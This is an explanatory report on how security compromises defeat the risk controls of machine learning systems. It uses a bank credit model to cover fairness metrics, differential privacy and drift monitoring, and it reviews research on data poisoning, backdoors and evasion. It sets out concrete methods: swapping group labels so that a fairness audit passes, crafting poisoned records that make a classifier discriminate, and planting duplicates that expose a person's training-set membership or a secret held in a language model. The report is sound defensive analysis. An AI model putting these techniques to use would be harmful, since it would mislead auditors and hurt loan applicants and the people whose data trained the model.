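# How Security Compromise Undermines the Risk Controls of Machine Learning Systems

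## What risk controls take for granted

A machine learning model follows rules that a training algorithm derives from data, rather than rules written by a programmer. For example, the algorithm can use past loans to work out a rule that separates good borrowers from bad ones. It stores the rule as numbers called weights. Organisations that rely on these models therefore judge them mostly by testing how often they are right, whether they treat groups of people differently, whether they reveal personal records from the training data, and whether they keep working as conditions change. A risk control is any test, guarantee, limit or monitoring step meant to keep a model's accuracy, fairness, privacy or stability within accepted bounds.

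These controls work only if the data, code, weights, instructions and test evidence are what their owner believes them to be, a condition called integrity. A security compromise is the loss of integrity, confidentiality or availability through a deliberate act. After a compromise, a control can still produce good figures even though the system no longer has the property they are supposed to measure.

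### A bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide on loan applications. It gathers records of twenty facts about each past borrower, called features, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, along with whether the person repaid or defaulted. Staff clean the records and split them into a training set that determines the weights, a validation set that helps the developers choose settings, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. The finished model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The bank lends when the score exceeds a cut-off.

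A separate team reviews the model before approval. (Banks also call this review "validation", though it has little to do with the validation set.) Once the model is in service, a monitoring team checks whether applicants and scores still resemble those of the test period.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm that runs it, and outputs. The bank has all nine, and someone could interfere with any of them. McGraw and colleagues consider the learning algorithm technically important but a far smaller security risk than the data used to train, test and operate the system.

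### What each control measures and depends on

Accuracy is the share of test records on which the model's prediction matches the real outcome. If the bank's test set holds 2,000 past borrowers and the model is right about 1,710 of them, its accuracy is 85.5%. (All figures about the bank are invented.) That figure applies to future applicants only if the recorded outcomes are true, the weights that passed the test are the weights now in service, and future applicants resemble the people in the test set. Statisticians call this last condition stationarity. McGraw and colleagues point out that a test set too similar to the training set can hide that a model has merely memorised its examples, while a test set too different from real applications does not measure true performance. Carelessness can cause either fault, and so can an insider who decides how records are split between the training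 and test sets.

Group fairness tests compare the model's decisions across groups of people. Let Ŷ be the decision (1 for a loan), Y the outcome (1 for repayment) and S the group (1 for the advantaged group, 0 for the other). Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, define the statistical parity difference as

SPD = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) |

which is the gap between the groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Their equalized odds difference is

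EOD = max over y ∈ {0, 1} of | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) |

When y = 1, the expression is the gap in true positive rates, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. When y = 0, it is the gap in false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get one. EOD is the larger of these two gaps, and both SPD and EOD range from 0 to 1.

The measures can disagree. The bank's test set has 1,000 people from each group. In the advantaged group 800 people repaid, and the model would lend to 720 of them and to 40 of the 200 defaulters. In the other group 600 repaid, and the model would lend to 510 of them and to 80 of the 400 defaulters. The approval rates are 76% and 59%, so SPD is 0.17. The true positive rates are 90% and 85% and the false positive rates are both 20%, so EOD is only 0.05. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed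 equalized odds because parity of approvals would rule out even a perfect predictor when groups repay at different rates, as they do here. Researchers often accept an SPD below 0.1, and the bank's model exceeds that limit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which covers eight domains including loans from the Lending Club platform, treats the limit as a research convention and not as a legal standard.

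Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, meaning they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. An auditor can therefore compute them without looking inside the model, but anyone who can edit those three columns can choose the result. If someone swaps the group label on a quarter of the test records in each group, the measured approval rates become 71.75% and 63.25%, and SPD falls to 0.085. The model now passes, although it treats every applicant exactly as before and its accuracy is still 85.5%.

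For privacy the bank can run a test and can also buy a guarantee. The test is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the bank trained a model only on customers in a debt-relief scheme, membership alone would reveal that a person had been in difficulty. In the form that *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) sets out, the attacker computes a score for a record x and a model θ and declares x a member when

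Score(x; θ) ≥ β

for some threshold β. The attack's true positive rate is the share of real members it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of outsiders it wrongly names. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, because average accuracy conceals the worst cases. Take an attack that identifies 10 of 1,000 members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. On an equal mix of members and outsiders it is right about 50.25% of the time, which looks harmless, and yet ten people have lost their privacy.

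The guarantee is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's results. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how a defence against one risk can raise or lower a model's susceptibility to others, give the standard definition. A procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set O of possible results,

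P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

With small ε and δ, the bank would have ended up with much the same model whether or not any one customer was in the data. A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain a certain customer and D′ leave her out, and let O be the set of models on which the attacker would declare her a member. The left side is then the true positive rate, the probability on the right is the false positive rate, and

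true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of the members. According to *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), the protection holds even against an adversary who knows every record but one and has unlimited background knowledge.

False loan records do not break this guarantee, because the inequality covers every possible pair of training sets, including corrupt ones. Developers usually obtain differential privacy by adding a calculated amount of random noise to each adjustment of the weights during training. If someone alters the code to remove the noise or make it predictable, the guarantee fails, even though the bank's files still list ε = 1. Code that no one has tampered with can also fall short. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes how a computer's limited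 numerical precision prevents a noisy computation from producing certain values, so a released number can reveal the private value under the noise.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew this dependence as a pyramid in the draft guidelines on differential privacy that it announced in December 2023. The privacy parameter ε is at the top, factors such as insufficient security are in the middle, and data collection is at the base. Each level protects privacy only as well as the levels beneath it allow. For example, a thief who copies the bank's loan file does not need to attack the model. When NIST announced the final guidelines in March 2025, it warned that adding noise incorrectly can jeopardise privacy.

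Drift monitoring, the remaining control, compares current applications and scores with a reference from the time of approval. Lenders often use the population stability index. The bank sorts scores into bands, takes the share of applicants in each band at approval (eᵢ) and now (aᵢ), and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The index is zero when the live shares match the reference shares and grows as they diverge. It depends on the stored reference, the logs of live applications and the alarm level, all kept in ordinary files that someone could change. Even if those files are intact, the index measures the overall distribution of applications, so a few doctored ones barely affect it. Thirty among 100,000 shift the share in any band by at most 0.03 percentage points, far too little to set off an alarm.

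### Methods of attack and the motives behind them

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use. In data poisoning, which is an attack on training, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the resulting model serves the attacker's aim. A loan broker who supplies records to the bank might be able to do this. Poisoning is also one way to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. As Duddu and colleagues describe it, the model maps any input with the trigger to the wrong answer and otherwise behaves normally, so testing on data without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor.

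An attacker can bypass the data by directly changing the model's learned weights, the training program, or an outside library that the program relies on. Vassilev and colleagues mention the random number generator as one possible target, and the bank's differential privacy depends on that component. McGraw and colleagues add the settings that developers choose before training starts, and consider hard-to-detect changes to them an ideal attack for an insider.

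Evasion leaves the bank's own components alone. The attacker alters an input, and an unaltered model gives the output the attacker wants.

Someone can falsify the evidence that a model works and leave the model itself unchanged. McGraw and colleagues list this under the heading "cooking the books", where someone arranges the evaluation data to make everything look great. The swapped group labels were an example. This is easy to overlook because research on attacks concentrates on the model. Vassilev and colleagues include "testing data control" in their list of attacker capabilities, but they mean altering the inputs of a deployed model. Their list does not include control over a test set or validation report like the bank's.

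The same catalogue sorts attackers' objectives by whether the system loses availability, integrity or privacy. It also helps the bank to ask what the attacker wants, since that affects which controls might detect the damage. Someone who wants disruption makes the model useless, which visibly lowers its accuracy. Someone who wants to harm a particular group can leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged. Chan and Tong designed their attack to go undetected wherever nobody monitors fairness for that group. An applicant or broker who wants money needs only a few wrong approvals, too few to noticeably change accuracy or the fairness measures. A thief who wants customer records or a copy of the model may not alter the system at all.

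### Evasion on a linear score

The bank's model is simple enough to show with exact numbers how evasion works. Its score is

R = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

where the x's are features on a common scale, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Suppose every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and an applicant can shade each feature by up to 0.1 without arousing suspicion. A change of dᵢ in each feature moves the score by w₁d₁ + … + w₂₀d₂₀. The applicant gets the most out of it by raising every feature with a positive weight and lowering every feature with a negative one. Each feature then contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the twenty together contribute 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, someone who scores 0.35 and deserves a refusal reaches 0.55 and gets the loan.

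Accidental errors of the same size change the score much less, because they partly cancel. If each feature is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the score typically moves by √20 × 0.01, or about 0.045 (one standard deviation). The deliberate change is more than four times as large. This gap widens as features are added, because the effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of features, while that of random errors grows only with its square root.

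Average test accuracy does not measure how the model performs when applicants shade their applications. The bank computed its 85.5% on applications that nobody had shaded. Suppose that 200 of the 480 defaulters whom the model correctly refuses score less than 0.2 below the cut-off. If all 200 shaded their applications, the model's errors would rise from 290 to 490 and its accuracy would fall to 75.5%. Another model with the same 85.5% accuracy might have only 20 defaulters in that range. To tell the two models apart, the bank has to run another test that looks for the worst permitted change to each input.

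The danger is limited because applicants must know or guess the sign of each weight, and cannot alter facts that the bank obtains from somebody else. If only five of the twenty features come from an applicant's own statements, the applicant can move the score by at most 0.05. Checking where features come from is therefore a defence that does not require changing the model. The usual defence within the model is adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs. Duddu and colleagues report that it makes a model more susceptible to membership inference, so a bank that uses it should run its privacy test again.

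### Common-cause failure

*Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum and the software company Immuta, is an early account of how privacy and security concerns overlap in machine learning. It distinguishes informational harms, in which a model leaks information that should stay private, from behavioural harms, in which someone manipulates what the model does. Its examples of poisoning include an artificially low insurance premium for a chosen person and a model trained to discriminate against a group, so a security failure could show up as a fairness failure. The discrimination example refers to a list of attacks and defences that the data scientist Patrick Hall published in March 2019. The report also observes that organisations often give privacy and security to separate teams despite the overlap, and holds that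 no one can ever certify a model as free from risk.

*Warning Signs* is about privacy and security, and it concentrates on outside attackers. Its argument also applies to the whole set of risk controls. Engineers call this problem a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that the designers had assumed were independent.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the bank runs three checks on a faulty model and each misses the fault 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that someone has falsified the evidence on which all three rely, and that in this case they all miss. The probability becomes

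0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, some twenty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the falsified evidence. A fourth independent check of the same quality, still using the shared evidence, would bring the figure down only to about 2.0%. Halving the chance of falsification would bring it down to 1.1%. A bank in this position gains more from protecting its evidence than from adding tests.

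The result depends heavily on the assumption that falsified evidence defeats every check. If each check still had an even chance of catching the fault, independently of the others, the probability that all three miss it would be about 0.35%, which is worse than 0.1% but well below 2.1%. There are reasons to expect this sort of partial failure. One falsifier could spoil both the bank's accuracy and fairness tests, because they share a test set, but may never have touched the training code on which its differential privacy depends. Poisoned training data can make a model unfair without weakening the fairness test, so a bank that ran the test on unfalsified records might well find the damage. Determining whether a real compromise defeats every control at once requires looking at the cases.

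## Poisoned training data that makes a classifier discriminate

An attacker can make a lender discriminate by putting false records in its model's training data, without touching the lender's code or the finished model. Chan and Tong published such an attack in November 2025. Their attacker does not tamper with the lender's tests, so we can ask which of them would catch the damage.

### The attacker's aims, access and budget

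The attacker wants to widen the gap between two groups, as measured by SPD and EOD, without losing so much accuracy that the victim refuses to use the model. Chan and Tong balance these conflicting aims with a scoring rule. The attacker prepares many candidate sets of false records (100 in the experiments) and trains a model with each. A candidate's score rises with the model's disparity and falls as the model loses accuracy, with an extra penalty if the model is less accurate than one trained on clean records.

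The attacker can read the entire training set and add records to it, but cannot change or delete the existing ones. The budget ε is the number of added records divided by the number of original ones. If one in eleven of the bank's records came from a broker, and all of the broker's records were false, the budget would be 0.1. The largest budget Chan and Tong allow is 1, which makes half of the training set false.

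They also assume that the model receives each person's group as an input. Lenders often leave out attributes such as gender, which would block the most direct route for this attack, though other features can partly reveal the group.

### Why the attack works on a naive Bayes classifier

A naive Bayes classifier estimates probabilities by counting training records. It assumes that features are independent of one another once the outcome is known, which is rarely true but keeps the calculation simple. For a person in group s with features x₁, …, x_K, the odds of approval are

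odds = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] · [P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)] · ∏ᵢ [P(xᵢ | Y = 1) / P(xᵢ | Y = 0)]

and the classifier approves when the odds exceed 1. The first factor reflects how common approval is overall, the second how much the person's group counts, and the rest how much the other features count.

Suppose a lender trains such a classifier to copy its loan officers' past decisions, where Y = 1 means approval. The training set has 500 people in each group, and the officers approved 300 in group 1 and 200 in group 0. Approvals and refusals both total 500, so the first factor is 1. The group factor is 300/200 = 1.5 for group 1 and 200/300, or about 0.67, for group 0.

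The attacker now adds k approved records to group 1 and k refused records to group 0. Approvals and refusals both rise to 500 + k, so the first factor stays at 1. The group factor for group 1 becomes

(300 + k) / 200

which is 1.75 for k = 50 and 2.5 for k = 200. For group 0 it falls to 0.57 and then to 0.4.

The other features lose influence at the same time. Suppose 70% of approved people and 35% of refused people had a steady job, in both groups. A steady job then doubles the odds of approval. The attacker gives steady jobs to half of the added approvals and half of the added refusals. With k = 200, a steady job appears in 450 of 700 approved records and 275 of 700 refused ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.64 instead of 2. The odds of approval for the four kinds of applicant are as follows.

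| Records added to each group | Group 1, steady job | Group 1, no steady job | Group 0, steady job | Group 0, no steady job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 3.28 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 4.09 | 1.47 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Before the attack, the classifier approves everyone with a steady job and nobody else. SPD is 0.07, because steady jobs are slightly more common in group 1, and EOD is 0. Adding 50 records to each group changes no decisions, but adding 200 to each makes the classifier approve everyone in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 0, which raises both SPD and EOD to their maximum of 1.

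Chan and Tong's theorem extends this to any number of features. They keep approvals and refusals equal in number, which fixes the first factor at 1. Every record they add to group 1 is an approval, so the group factor grows without limit for group 1 and shrinks towards zero for group 0. The added records have random feature values. As more are added, each value becomes equally common among approvals and refusals, and the remaining factors all approach 1, so the group eventually decides every case.

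The guarantee holds only if the attacker can add an unlimited number of records. Someone in group 0 might have features that together favour approval by 20 to 1. If those features kept their full weight, the attacker would need 20 × 200/(300 + k) < 1, or more than 3,700 added records in each group, to corrupt a training set of 1,000. The random feature values would weaken the 20 to 1 ratio and reduce this number, but Chan and Tong give no bound on how many records are enough.

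An attacker who can add only a limited number of records uses the features of real people. The attacker runs a stand-in model to find members of group 1 it would refuse and members of group 0 it would approve, then adds copies of their records to the training data with the opposite decision. These copies resemble the cases the target classifier will handle in use, so the attacker needs fewer of them.

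### What the attack achieved in experiments

Chan and Tong used three public datasets that are common in fairness research and grouped people by gender. The datasets contain 800 German credit records, 1,500 responses to a survey on drug use, and 5,771 records from COMPAS, which covers whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. The four model types were naive Bayes, logistic regression (a weighted sum like the bank's score, converted to a probability), decision trees (a series of yes-or-no questions), and k-nearest neighbours (which assigns the majority label among the most similar training records).

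They compared their method with the anchoring attack that Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. The attacker picks a person and adds false records with the same group and nearly the same features but the opposite label. For ε = 1, the table shows changes relative to a model trained on clean data. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points. The last two columns are for the version of anchoring that picks targets at random and selects the most unfair result.

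| Data | Model | EOD, new attack | Accuracy, new attack | EOD, anchoring | Accuracy, anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Naive Bayes | +0.453 | −41.0 | +0.306 | −6.5 |
| German | Logistic regression | +0.828 | −23.5 | +0.370 | −6.5 |
| German | Decision tree | +0.765 | −21.5 | +0.214 | −10.0 |
| German | Nearest neighbours | +0.324 | −18.5 | −0.010 | −1.5 |
| Drug use | Naive Bayes | +0.825 | −40.5 | +0.419 | −11.2 |
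| Drug use | Logistic regression | +0.834 | −24.4 | +0.439 | −14.5 |
| Drug use | Decision tree | +0.729 | −20.5 | +0.113 | −13.2 |
| Drug use | Nearest neighbours | +0.749 | −24.9 | +0.082 | −7.0 |
| COMPAS | Naive Bayes | +0.775 | −41.9 | +0.373 | −6.5 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | +0.770 | −28.1 | +0.665 | −13.4 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | +0.775 | −30.6 | −0.036 | −1.7 |
| COMPAS | Nearest neighbours | +0.159 | −4.4 | +0.053 | −5.5 |

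The new attack raised EOD in all twelve settings, and by more than 0.7 in nine of them. EOD reached 1 in four settings. Because EOD cannot exceed 1, each increase also limits how high the clean model's EOD could have been. For logistic regression on the drug data, an increase of 0.834 means the clean model's EOD was at most 0.166.

Accuracy fell by 18.5 to 41.9 points in eleven of the twelve settings. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and Tong's description of an attack that needs only a small fraction of false records and preserves overall performance. They also tested smaller shares of false records, and at most of these their attack raised disparity more than older attacks did. But the largest effects came when half the training set was false, and few organisations would deploy a model that had lost 20 points of accuracy.

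The new attack's advantage over anchoring also depends on the model. For naive Bayes and logistic regression, anchoring caused more disparity per point of accuracy lost in five of the six settings. For decision trees and nearest neighbours, the new attack did better in all six. This is its main advance, because earlier methods had hardly worked on those models. Its weakest result was for nearest neighbours on COMPAS. Chan and Tong did not include the second attack from the 2020 paper, which Mehrabi and colleagues had found more damaging to fairness than anchoring. They also left for later the case where the attacker's stand-in model differs from the victim's.

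A large loss of accuracy reveals the attack only if the test records are clean. In the example with k = 200, the poisoned classifier agrees with the loan officers on 600 of the 1,000 real people, so its accuracy falls from 67.5% to 60%. But if the false records entered the data before anyone set aside a test set, the classifier would also match the labels on all 400 false records. Its expected accuracy on a random test set would then be 1,000/1,400, or 71.4%, which the lender would see as an improvement. The fairness test on the same records would still show an SPD of 1.

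### Earlier attacks on fairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed an early attack of this kind. They start with a false record, calculate how small changes to its features would affect the model's treatment of the two groups, and move it step by step in the most harmful direction. Their target is the disparate impact ratio, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the ratio should be at least 0.8. (The bank's approval rates of 59% and 76% give 0.78.)

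On COMPAS, an attacker with full knowledge of the model made it less fair with only a modest effect on accuracy. An attacker who used a substitute model also succeeded, but once false records exceeded about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes dropped sharply enough to be noticeable. False records designed for logistic regression also harmed naive Bayes models and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They had less effect on decision trees and on random forests, which combine many trees.

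Mehrabi and colleagues added a way to avoid data filters. Their attacker adjusts each false record until it falls within the range that an anomaly detector accepts. A filter that removes odd-looking records may therefore offer little protection, although they left open whether defences designed for other kinds of poisoning would help. Their second attack, the influence attack, maximises a combination of lost accuracy and unfairness, and the attacker can choose the weight of each. (Their "EOD" is the gap in true positive rates alone, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

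Both teams also ran poisoning attacks designed only to reduce accuracy, and these affected fairness much less. An organisation that has tested its model only against these attacks has learned little about its exposure to poisoning that targets fairness.

### Whether fairness constraints make poisoning easier

Chan and Tong attacked models trained without a fairness constraint. A lender could instead require the training algorithm to keep the fairness gap on the training data below a set limit, but Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that this can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. The tighter they set the limit on equalized odds, the more an attacker could reduce accuracy, well beyond what was possible with an unconstrained model. The attacker could do this just by choosing which genuine records entered the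 training set, without altering any of them. The attack worked best when the extra records came from people in the smallest group who had that group's rarer outcome.

Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 50 defaulters from group 0 and 5,000 from group 1, and the model wrongly approves 10% of each. The attacker adds 50 more group 0 defaulters who look exactly like good borrowers, and the model approves them all. The error rate for group 0 defaulters rises to (5 + 50)/100 = 55%. Exact fairness requires the two groups to have the same error rate, and one way to achieve this on the training data is to wrongly approve 55% of group 1 defaulters as well. Among ordinary applicants, the model then wrongly approves 10% of group 0 defaulters and 55% of group 1 defaulters, so it has become both less accurate and less fair.

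Chang and colleagues also found in experiments that models that met the fairness limit on the poisoned training data exceeded it on clean test data. Some discriminated more than models trained without any constraint.

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, obtained more mixed results. They attacked support vector machines on COMPAS, with race as the group and a budget of 10%. In one attack, which only selects genuine records and aims entirely at fairness, the outcome depended on the limit:

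| Fairness measure | Limit δ | Gap, clean | Gap, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| Equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.185 | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.195 | 88.7% | 85.3% |
| Demographic parity | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 76.8% | 75.0% |

Demographic parity requires SPD to be small. The tighter limit made the model more vulnerable under equalized odds, as Chang and colleagues had found, but left the attacker almost no effect on the gap under demographic parity. A second attack, which flips some labels, produced the same contrast. When the attacker could change features, however, the gap under equalized odds often shrank as the limit tightened. The extra vulnerability therefore seems to occur only with particular combinations of constraint and attack, and Van and colleagues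 say that theory has yet to explain the pattern.

Van and colleagues also show that an attacker can do damage with a far smaller budget than in Chan and Tong's table. With equalized odds and δ = 0.12, changing features raised the gap from 0.108 to 0.195 and lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. However, the clean accuracy of 95% is inflated because they had moved the hardest 40% of the records out of the clean and test data and into the pool the attacker chose from.

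Poisoned records are harder to find when several organisations train a model together and share only updates to its weights, because no one can see all the data. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack on this kind of training that raised disparity by 90% in its strongest setting. According to the paper, FairFed, a method for combining updates fairly, did not contain the attack. The paper proposes a new rule for combining updates that limits each participant's influence, but nobody has yet tested the attack against this type of rule.

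### Exploiting bias that is already in a model

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoning because it uses associations the model has already learned. The attacker can only send images to a classifier and read its answers. The attacker applies the same mask, a patchwork of changes to brightness, colour, compression and shape, to every image and interprets the classifier's answers as answers to a different question. A search program finds the mask by trying many, keeping those that best separate two groups, and varying them.

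Their main target was FalconsAI, a commercial-grade classifier that labels images as normal or "not safe for work" (NSFW), a category that includes sexual and violent content. With a suitable mask, its answers separated black from white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy in three runs. For gender, and for age above or below 25, accuracy was 64% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each search for a mask took about five hours on one computer and could require around 26 million queries.

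Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, though nobody plants it and the classifier behaves as usual for everyone else. The danger is that someone can use a company's service for demographic sorting that the company never intended. It is less clear whether the classifier treats ordinary photographs unfairly. In all 12 runs that Cerreta and Costa examined for ethnicity, the search produced masks that mapped white faces to NSFW. They consider this a reason to investigate, but not proof of bias. They also made a handwritten-digit classifier, which had no demographic bias to exploit, distinguish the letters A and B with 96% accuracy. Since the masks alter brightness and colour, the NSFW classifier may just be reacting to skin tone in heavily altered images.

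They discuss six defences:

- auditing the model for fairness and retraining it to remove any bias
- checking before release whether systematic changes to images shift its answers for some groups
- recalibrating the confidence scores that guide the search
- examining which parts of an image drive a decision
- monitoring or limiting queries
- randomly altering incoming images

They tested only a simplified form of the last, with fixed shifts, blurring, compression and brightness changes, and it reduced the attacker's accuracy by at most 2.1%. They concluded that attackers "cannot be effectively countered", but they dismissed the other five by argument, without testing them. Query limits look more promising than they concluded, because the search needs so many queries.

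### Whether fairness monitoring would expose poisoning

Chan and Tong largely accept that a lender who routinely measures fairness would notice these poisoning attacks, and they recommend monitoring. Rises in EOD of 0.7 would be unmistakable on clean test records with correct group labels. An attacker who settles for a smaller rise still risks discovery if the groups are large. With 1,000 people in each group and approval rates of 76% and 59%, the measured SPD has a standard deviation of about 0.02 from chance alone, so a rise of 0.05 would stand out. With 100 people in each group, the standard deviation is 0.065, and the same rise would be hard to distinguish from chance.

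The lender has to run the test on records that the attacker could not influence. Chang and colleagues' models passed it on poisoned training data but failed it on clean data. Live monitoring avoids that problem, but the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can therefore compute SPD, which requires only its decisions, but not EOD, which requires outcomes for everyone.

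It also has to monitor the right groups. Suppose half of the women who apply are over 50, and poisoned data lower their approval rate from 59% to 39% while raising that of younger women from 59% to 79%. The approval rate for women as a whole is still 59%, and the gender gap is unchanged. A test that combines age and gender would reveal the change.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) observes that most institutions that audit for fairness lack complete demographic data, and that the gaps affect both the disparities they report and the remedies they choose. Suppose the bank asks applicants to state their group voluntarily. In the disadvantaged group, 80% of the 590 people who got loans answer, but only 40% of the 410 who were refused do. The bank then sees 472 approvals among 636 people, a rate of 74%. If the other group's rate is still 76%, SPD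 appears to be 0.02 when it is 0.17. If approved and refused applicants were equally likely to answer, even a low response rate would leave the measured approval rate right on average, though less precise.

According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring in hiring, it is nearly impossible that people volunteer such data completely at random. One remedy is to estimate the groups of people who did not answer, using a model built from those who did. This can work if the observed features account for who answers, but the estimates may leak sensitive information. A poisoner can benefit from these gaps in the data even if they did not create them.

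An attacker may also corrupt the group labels used for monitoring, as in the earlier example where swapping a quarter of them halved the bank's SPD. (A company can deceive its auditor more simply by choosing a flattering sample of its records, as *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes.) In general, if someone swaps the labels of a fraction q of people in each of two equally large groups, then

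measured SPD = (1 − 2q) · true SPD

for q up to one half. For the bank, about 21% would have been enough to pass. Hiding an SPD of 1 requires swapping more than 45%, which makes the labels almost random and easy to expose by checking a few dozen against the original application forms. An attacker who controls the labels thus has most to gain from a modest disparity, which also tends to cost the least accuracy.

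## Poisoned data and models that expose private records

Someone who can add false records to a training set may want to learn about the people whose genuine records are in it. For the loan broker, these would be the bank's other customers. Poisoned data can make a model reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data and, in some experiments, parts of that record. An attacker can also get this information by tampering with a ready-made model that an organisation downloads and trains further on its own data.

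### How false records make a genuine one stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) combined poisoning with membership inference, two kinds of attack that researchers had mostly studied separately. The attacker adds records to the training data once and can then only query the finished model. The attacker knows the contents of the target's record and wants to find out whether it was in the training data.

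The attack is easiest to follow on a nearest-neighbours classifier. Suppose the bank trains one only on customers in its debt-relief scheme, and the classifier gives each person the majority label among the five most similar training records. The attacker wants to know whether a woman who repaid her loan was in the scheme. The attacker adds four copies of her record, two labelled "repaid" and two labelled "defaulted", and a fifth record that is almost identical and labelled "defaulted". If her real record is in the training data, the five closest records are that one and the four copies, and the majority label is "repaid", by three to two. If it is absent, the almost identical record is the fifth closest, and the majority label is "defaulted", by three to two. As long as nobody else's record is as close to hers, a single query reveals whether she was in the scheme.

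The false records work by making the model's classification of her depend on her own record. Adding many correct copies would be useless, because the model would then classify her correctly whether or not she was in the scheme.

Neural networks, which pass data through many layers of weighted sums, rarely produce such an exact tie. Tramèr and colleagues instead added several copies of the target with the same wrong label. These copies teach the network the wrong label, so a genuine record with the right label noticeably raises its confidence in the right one. For one picture of a ship, the network's confidence in "ship" was between 99.99% and 100% if the picture had been in the training data and between 99.98% and 100% if it had not, so the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture had been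 in the training data and between 0% and 2.4% if it had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the picture had been in the training data.

### How much poisoning increased the leakage

In the main experiments, each network was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The table also covers two other attacks. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and works out a missing feature, here the gender of people in a census dataset. In data extraction, the attacker recovers a secret from a language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text. The secret here was a random six-digit number in a collection of Wikipedia articles.

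| Attack | False records | Measure | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one photograph | 8 copies (0.03% of the data) | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% |
| Membership of any photograph | Half of the data | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 9% | 16% |
| Gender | 16 per person | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 1% | 30% |
| Six-digit number | 64 sentences (0.3% of the data) | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

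Without poisoning, the gender attack did worse than guessing from the person's other features. The result for the six-digit number required an attacker who could also choose the text just before the secret. An attacker who could only add false continuations gained less.

Poisoning had the largest effect on the records that had seemed safest. Membership inference normally works best on unusual records, and without poisoning it had a true positive rate of 73% for the most exposed 5% of photographs. For the least exposed 5%, four false copies raised the rate from 0.1% to 43%. A bank that tests its model on clean data and finds that ordinary customers are safe cannot assume they would remain safe if the model were poisoned.

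A drop in accuracy would not necessarily reveal the attack either. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted 250 photographs at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies in total, accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An attacker interested in one person would add only a handful of copies. However, the researchers did not try to hide the false records, and a bank that searched for near-identical applications with conflicting outcomes might well find such records.

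Organisations lose that option when they train a model together without showing each other their data. Secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods, lets two hospitals do this and guarantees that neither learns anything beyond the finished model. The guarantee does not limit what the finished model leaks. In the experiment where half of the data was poisoned, one party followed the protocol exactly but chose harmful records to contribute.

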